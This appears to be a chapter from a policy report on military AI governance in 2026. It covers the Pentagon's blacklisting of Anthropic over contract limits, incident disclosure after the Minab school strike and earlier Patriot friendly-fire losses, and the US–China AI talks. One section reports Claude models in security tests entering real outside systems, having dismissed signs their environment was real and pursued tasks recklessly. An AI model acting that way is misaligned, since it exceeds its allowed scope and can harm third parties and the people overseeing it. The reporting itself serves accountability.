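Testing bodies can report what a model can do, but they have no say over how an army uses it. In the United States, the nearest thing to a rule on military use has been a clause in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from two uses of its Claude models. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. The company refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted it. Of the four meanings of taking part, this case is about obeying the rules, specifically whether a military customer will accept safety limits that a civilian company wrote.

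### What the contract ruled out

In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, described Anthropic's earlier work with the government in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

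Military users had a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Claude also ran inside the Maven system. The terms still ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting a machine decide to kill without a person's approval.

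Only the contract enforced these limits. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company couldn't see what military users typed, change the model or switch it off. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak.

### The deadline and the blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

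| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company; OpenAI announces its own deal |
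| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk and notifies the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the bans and one version of the designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the other version in force for the time being |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
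| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term that normally means a supplier that might hide sabotage in its products. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, which would treat Anthropic as indispensable rather than as a danger.

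The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after the designation, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His and Trump's posts contain insults, but also a serious argument. American officers answer to the law, to Congress and to an elected president, so it's hard to see why a chief executive, who answers to shareholders, should overrule them on warfare. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of "mission-critical"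 AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

Someone also has to interpret such limits, perhaps quickly. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could train its own views into the next version of Claude. Safeguards had already caused a milder problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic fixed it.

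Anthropic's first claim was technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based the limits on what it knew about how its models fail, and that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to decide whom to kill. Aircraft makers also publish their planes' safe operating limits, and air forces don't regard those limits as a veto over their operations.

Its other claim concerned American law, which lets the government buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers. Until recently, no agency had enough staff to piece together the lives of millions of people from that data, but an AI model could do it cheaply. "All lawful uses" might therefore include surveillance that Congress has never considered. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so "veto" was a strange word for his refusal to sell one product for two purposes.

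The technical claim doesn't justify a permanent ban. A better response would be a standard of reliability that a model must meet before it controls a weapon, and the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it. The legal claim seems stronger to the extent that the law doesn't address a use, because requiring that use to be "lawful" then doesn't restrict it. But a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Chauncey Starr called for a public decision about acceptable risk, and private emails between a chief executive and a Pentagon official don't amount to one, whichever of them prevails.

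### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders and to the designation under the Pentagon's supply-chain law. The challenge to the designation under a broader 2018 law, which covers purchasing across the government, went straight to the appeals court in Washington.

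The Pentagon's own law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lin ruled that this means covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government had already weakened its case by then. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. He dropped that claim within a week, and the government then argued that the company might poison a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

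The Pentagon's only remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press. Lin found that the government had punished the company for protected speech. She also found that the Pentagon had ignored its own regulations, which require a senior intelligence official to assess the risk. Michael had instead written the assessment himself while negotiating the contract.

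The 2018 law's wider definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't help the company either, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

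Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree about Hegseth's motive, and there is some evidence for each view. He tied his threat of 24 February to the contract term, which supports the appeals court's view. But if the department merely distrusted Anthropic's product, it could have stopped buying it without forbidding its contractors to do unrelated business with the company, which supports Lin's view.

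Nobody can fully predict what these models will do. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon treated this unpredictability as a reason to distrust Claude, while Anthropic treated it as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons. Anthropic's argument holds up better, because the same uncertainty applies to every model the Pentagon could buy instead.

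Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to keep buying from a supplier on the supplier's terms. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes, but even she wrote that the department is free to choose another company. So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including work that contractors do on them, while Anthropic can still sell to the rest of the government and to those contractors for other purposes.

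The litigation could last for years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its October petition for rehearing that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

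### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gave a personal view of it soon afterwards in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. On his account, OpenAI's limits look much like the ones that got Anthropic blacklisted:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
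| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No domestic mass surveillance, including through commercially available data |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own technical safeguards, and its engineers on site |
| Military intelligence agencies | Could use Claude | Excluded at first, including the NSA |

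Barak would rather his company did no work on weapons or spying, but he thought the deal gave it a chance to measure and guard against the risk of mass surveillance, as it does with biological weapons. He puts more faith in the safeguards than in the contract. A filter that misses many individual requests could still detect surveillance of millions of people, because it would involve so many requests.

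Barak acknowledges gaps in the agreement. The Pentagon gave up little by accepting the ban on directing weapons, since a drone that must keep flying when the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a model in a distant data centre. The agreement doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners or cover domestic agencies such as the FBI. The military might eventually use OpenAI's models to help people select targets, which Barak would accept only after very extensive testing.

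Amodei was much harsher in a memo to his staff, which the press later published and Lin's order quotes. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "just straight up lies". He had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

However, Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably contains it. If so, the contract's bans might cover only what the law already forbids, or they might conflict with that language. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has published only excerpts. Barak complains that people parse the wording too closely, and he is right that detecting a violation takes more than wording. But the wording will matter a great deal if OpenAI's engineers see a use they consider forbidden and the Pentagon insists it is lawful.

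OpenAI's safeguards also appear to give it more power to interfere with military work than Anthropic had. By the appeals court's reasoning, OpenAI could fit the definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well as Anthropic does. The difference is that the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's terms, which makes Henderson's warning more convincing.

OpenAI's leaders promised to announce it if they began working with the military's intelligence agencies. By late 2026 the company was reporting its cryptographic discoveries to the NSA, but that is different from supplying the agency with a model for spying. The public depends on OpenAI's promise to learn whether the company still excludes these agencies.

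### What one supplier's refusal achieved

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals were calling small military AI companies they had previously overlooked. The race models predict this kind of pressure on a careful competitor.

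The Pentagon had planned to finish replacing Claude by the end of August, but Claude was built into so many systems that the work ran late. The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using Claude and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by months and didn't keep AI out of either forbidden use.

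Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures that followed its refusal could cost it between half and all of its revenue from military-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen. Both can be true because Anthropic sells mostly to civilian businesses. A supplier that depended on military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

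A contract is a weak safety rule because it binds only the parties that sign it, and either side can reopen it when it runs out. Its terms are also usually secret. The public knows this much about Anthropic's terms because the talks collapsed and the lawsuits brought the emails into court, while the Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies remain largely hidden. If Congress wrote the same two limits into law, no supplier could win business by dropping them, and Hegseth's objection to unelected executives would no longer apply.

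Security agencies continued some of their work sharing knowledge of threats and helping to test models, which was never in dispute. In April, the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on safety four days after the appeals court ruled against the company. Michael, who had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", later became a deputy on the task force that supervises the accord's timetable.

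The dispute disrupted Anthropic's work with one of its safety partners. The National Nuclear Security Administration had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. After Trump's order in February, the agency told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders affected the classifier.

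## What the public learns when military AI goes wrong

Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the public sees even less. Outsiders mostly learn how military AI works after it fails and someone investigates. This concerns two of the four meanings of taking part: whether armed forces follow the same accident-reporting rules as civilians, and whether they share knowledge of their mistakes with people who could avoid repeating them.

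The American military's record on disclosure is mixed. Investigators published a good account of what had gone wrong after Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. But when a school in Iran was destroyed in February 2026, the Pentagon had still published no findings nearly nine months later.

### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. In 2003 its software followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so many people wouldn't call it AI today. But it sorted targets faster than its crew could check them, a problem that modern systems share.

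On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had misclassified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, based on its flight path. The battery's crew therefore thought they were its target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

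A British board of inquiry published its findings in May 2004. It described several failures that had coincided:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad and took no account of which missiles Iraq actually had.
- The Tornado's transponder, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that a plane is friendly, had probably failed.
- The battery lacked some of the codes for that challenge, and the equipment that would have linked it to other units hadn't arrived.
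- The crew had trained to recognise threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had mistaken the plane for a ballistic missile. Crews had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the system fired because it was still set to do so automatically.

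The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, released a short summary of its own review in January 2005. The board found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited defense against a mass missile attack. But in Iraq, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Almost everything on the radar was friendly, so even a small error rate was dangerous. The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

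The Army revised its classification rules and firing procedures. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the response, wrote in 2017 that the Army had found the software easier to improve than its crews' training and experience. He also wrote that test reports from before the war had mentioned the misclassification problem, but that nobody had fixed it or made sure the crews knew about it.

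### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children.

Some of what happened is well established and does not depend on the accounts of anonymous officials. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later lowered the figure to 156, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that weapons experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has.

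The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years. The school's website had photographs of pupils, and satellite images showed playground markings. Amnesty International (2026) saw people in front of the building in an image from December 2025.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". He didn't accept responsibility, and described the school as "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base". In September, a UN fact-finding mission found no evidence of military use at the school. It had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the attack recklessly, which it called a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

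Most of the explanation for the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters:

- A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). Officers had worked out the target's coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).
- An analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people preparing targets didn't know, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).
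- Databases warned that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", as CNN's sources put it to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

These accounts fit together, but nobody outside the government can check them against the records.

### What AI had to do with it

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers worked at once and had presumably prepared some targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what such systems give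 them.

The public doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or merely displayed it. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, The New York Times reported in March. It also reported that Claude didn't create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. O'Connor cites reports in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

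The last two causes suggest different remedies. If officers trusted Maven too much, as the Patriot crews trusted their software, they need more time and better training to question it. If a database displayed a correct warning and commanders overrode it, the military may need to make such warnings harder to ignore. Both could have happened, since officers in a hurry might accept a suggested target and skip the warning. Without the investigation's findings, other armed forces can't tell which remedy would have saved the children.

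The companies have said little that helps the public understand what happened. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but the Pentagon holds much of the evidence that could prove it right or wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is believable given how little Anthropic could see, but it also means the company couldn't look for a fault in its own model.

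The same lack of data makes it hard to settle the wider argument about whether AI makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence it does. But a rise in deaths wouldn't prove that AI makes strikes less accurate, since AI also lets a military hit more targets. A fair test would compare deaths per strike on similar targets with and without AI. The lack of data also makes it hard to test Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that looser safety language lowers military standards.

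### What the Pentagon released

CNN's sources told Cohen that the first two stages of the Pentagon's usual damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). An unnamed general from outside Central Command led the investigation. Lawmakers say he submitted a report in April.

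Central Command kept the report, and Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds told the Associated Press that he expected a full report. Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but said in July that a mistake based on old intelligence was possible. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released any findings as of 26 November.

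The Pentagon has acted faster before. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, but admitted the mistake within three weeks, after journalists had investigated. That November the Air Force's inspector general publicly described the main errors, including confirmation bias, though his full report stayed secret. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their assumptions.

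### Civilian disclosures in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributed the incidents partly to this mistake, but also concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

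Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July, when a Claude model it was testing acted against a real software project. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in which it said that no harm had resulted and acknowledged running the test with internet access on and some safeguards off. When its staff replayed the scenario with changes, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. This suggests to developers that a clearer instruction might not have prevented the incident.

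Neither organisation published its complete test logs, so readers have to trust that these were all the incidents and that the published evidence is representative. Even so, other testers can check whether their own test environments are cut off from the internet, and they know that a model may not stop when it encounters signs of a connection.

These cases make civilians look better than they should, because nobody died and the companies weren't accused of war crimes. A closer comparison is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in Arizona in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency independent of the companies and their regulators, published a preliminary report two months later and a full one in November 2019. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her, and the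 safety driver was looking at a phone. As with Patriot, a machine misclassified something and the person supervising it didn't catch the error in time.

Civilian companies can also hide information about accidents. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise dragged a woman about six metres along a San Francisco street. The company left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. It became public because officials could demand the video and suspend the company's permits. What the public learns may therefore depend mostly on whether someone outside the organisation can obtain the records, which is possible in military cases too.

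| Case | Time to disclosure | Who investigated | What they published | Could others learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Days for Patriot's likely role; 14 to 22 months for detailed findings | The two militaries and the Defense Science Board | Causes and recommendations | Yes |
| Kabul, 2021 | Under three weeks; two months for causes | Air Force inspector general | A summary | Partly |
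| Minab, 2026 | No official findings after almost nine months | A general outside Central Command | Nothing | Only from journalists and outside investigators |
| Uber, 2018 | Two months; 20 months for the full report | An independent federal agency | Full report and much of the evidence | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Disclosures from July to September | Anthropic | Causes and its judgement of the models | Yes, if they trust Anthropic |
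| UK institute's test, 2026 | About three months for the full account | The institute | Causes and results of replays | Yes |

### Reasons for secrecy

The United States was still fighting Iran in November, and a detailed account of how it chooses targets could help Iran protect them. If Iran learned which signs make analysts classify a building as civilian, it could paint playground markings on a barracks. A report might also reveal how sharp American satellite images are or who supplied a piece of intelligence. A government at war also doesn't want to give its enemy material for propaganda. Iran has already used the dead children for propaganda, and its football team wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup.

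Investigators also need witnesses to be honest, which is harder if their words may end up in court. For this reason, the US Air Force investigates serious crashes twice. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses what they say only to prevent accidents, while a separate board writes a report for the public.

These are good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but they don't explain why the Pentagon has withheld all of it. Iran already knows that the United States uses old intelligence, and the Pentagon's silence has left Iranian state media to tell the story. These reasons are even weaker explanations for keeping the findings from American officers. Cohen's sources said that only a handful could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid mistakes.

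The sources also said that Central Command never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a full review that DIA analysts would normally carry out. They suspected that this was damage control. A year earlier the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the government later fired the agency's director. Another official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. That might justify delaying the final report, but not the lack of an interim warning. Air-crash investigators often issue urgent recommendations long before they finish.

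### Learning without publishing everything

Inspectors general are the most obvious option. They can see classified material, work inside the government and report to Congress, and the Kabul case shows that an inspector general can publish the lessons while keeping the evidence secret. But they need protection from the people they investigate, and Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration fired several inspectors general. In 2025 the administration also ended a programme for reducing civilian harm that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped updates to the lists of schools and hospitals that forces must not strike.

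Outside reviewers with security clearances could do some of the same work. The Defense Science Board did this for Patriot, and its public summary was only a few pages long. A panel on AI should include people who can examine software, not just retired officers. Staff from the government's AI testing centre would be suitable if they could report without White House approval. The panel's value would depend on who chose its members and whether it could publish a summary over the Pentagon's objections.

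Aviation offers a way to learn from mistakes before anyone dies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Minab analyst's discovery and the warnings in the Patriot test reports seem likewise not to have reached the people who needed them.

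The American government responded with a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots and controllers describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the regulator that could punish them. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

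A military version of the aviation reporting system could collect near misses from analysts and operators, such as a target that passed review with no recent imagery. An organisation outside the chain of command would have to run it, with staff cleared to read the reports. The reports would be harder to anonymise than in aviation because a small targeting team might recognise its own case. The aviation system leaves accidents to formal investigators, so a military copy wouldn't have replaced the investigation into Minab, but it might have alerted somebody to the outdated database earlier.

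Any of these methods would also need a way to get the lessons to people who could use them. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for tools that prevent it, "so they don't get them". Software suppliers can't build such tools well if nobody tells them how the last system failed. The companies that replaced Anthropic need this information as much as Anthropic did, and so do other armies. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer had no official findings to compare with Ukraine's experience.

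Sharing findings with rival governments is harder, and a Pentagon that restricts findings among its own officers is unlikely to share many with China through an AI incident channel. But some lessons are general enough to share with almost anyone. Advice to check when someone last confirmed a building's use would reveal no secret source and would help any military that keeps its targets in a database.

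## The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. This was the most practical result on AI from three meetings that year between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The talks mostly concern two of the four meanings of security agencies taking part in AI safety. Armed forces would have to obey a promise about military AI, and an incident channel depends on knowledge of threats that intelligence agencies often get first. Neither government has announced a way to verify the other's promises.

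### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip exports. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

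In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. This narrow limit leaves both countries free to use AI to watch for incoming missiles or suggest a response. A president with minutes to judge a machine's warning would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003. A much wider limit may not be possible. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the view that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and the two sides should look for red lines they can both accept.

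The Geneva channel ended after the American government changed in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the channel had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. Geopolitechs gives a simpler explanation, that the Trump administration was lukewarm about the talks and cared more about chips. Better staffing probably wouldn't have kept the channel open without the new president's support.

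### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more limited aim on CNBC, which was to agree on practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs.

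By September, each government suspected that warnings about AI were a trick to help the other. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "fearmongering" meant to benefit the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The tone had improved by the time Xi visited Washington later that month. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed safeguards. Trump also said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

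The White House published a fact sheet on the visit late the next day. It contains two agreements on AI:

- The countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026.
- They agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The Chinese government's version of this passage is almost identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "super intelligence", the term that the White House had announced both leaders agreed to use. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so neither version specifies how serious an incident has to be.

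It is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is an AI incident, and so is the theft of a frontier model. According to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security at talks before the summit. The fact sheet doesn't include that limit, which would have excluded the car crash.

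CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments announced this agreement separately from the AI channel, although an AI incident could easily become a military crisis.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control.

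The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

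The first version would require human involvement every time a drone chose a target. The third would allow a general to launch an invasion and leave the rest to machines. The strike that destroyed the school in Minab would probably have complied with all three, because officers reportedly prepared the target.

Unlike the Lima statement, which exists in writing, the Shenzhen understanding seems to have no published text and no matching Chinese statement, so Bessent's interview is the main evidence for it. Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with what Bessent said, but they don't mention weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

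The understanding is also hard to reconcile with the administration's conduct at home. In February the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. Officials could reply that a president may accept a limit that a supplier has no right to impose. If that is their view, they could now write the president's limit into the Pentagon's rules, and American commanders would have to follow it whatever China did.

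### Who sits at the table

| Date | Place | Who led or met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and the US trade representative; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First session of the dialogue, by China's count |
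| 24–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Dialogue named; incident channel agreed |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

The dialogue began as part of trade talks in New York, where Bessent, the trade representative Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng discussed AI as well as tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names no defence or intelligence official from either country, though some may have attended unannounced.

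It is less clear whether the two governments have held another session of the dialogue since. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session that month. If there wasn't one, the November exchange was limited to what Trump and Xi said about AI in a one-hour meeting that also had to cover trade and Iran.

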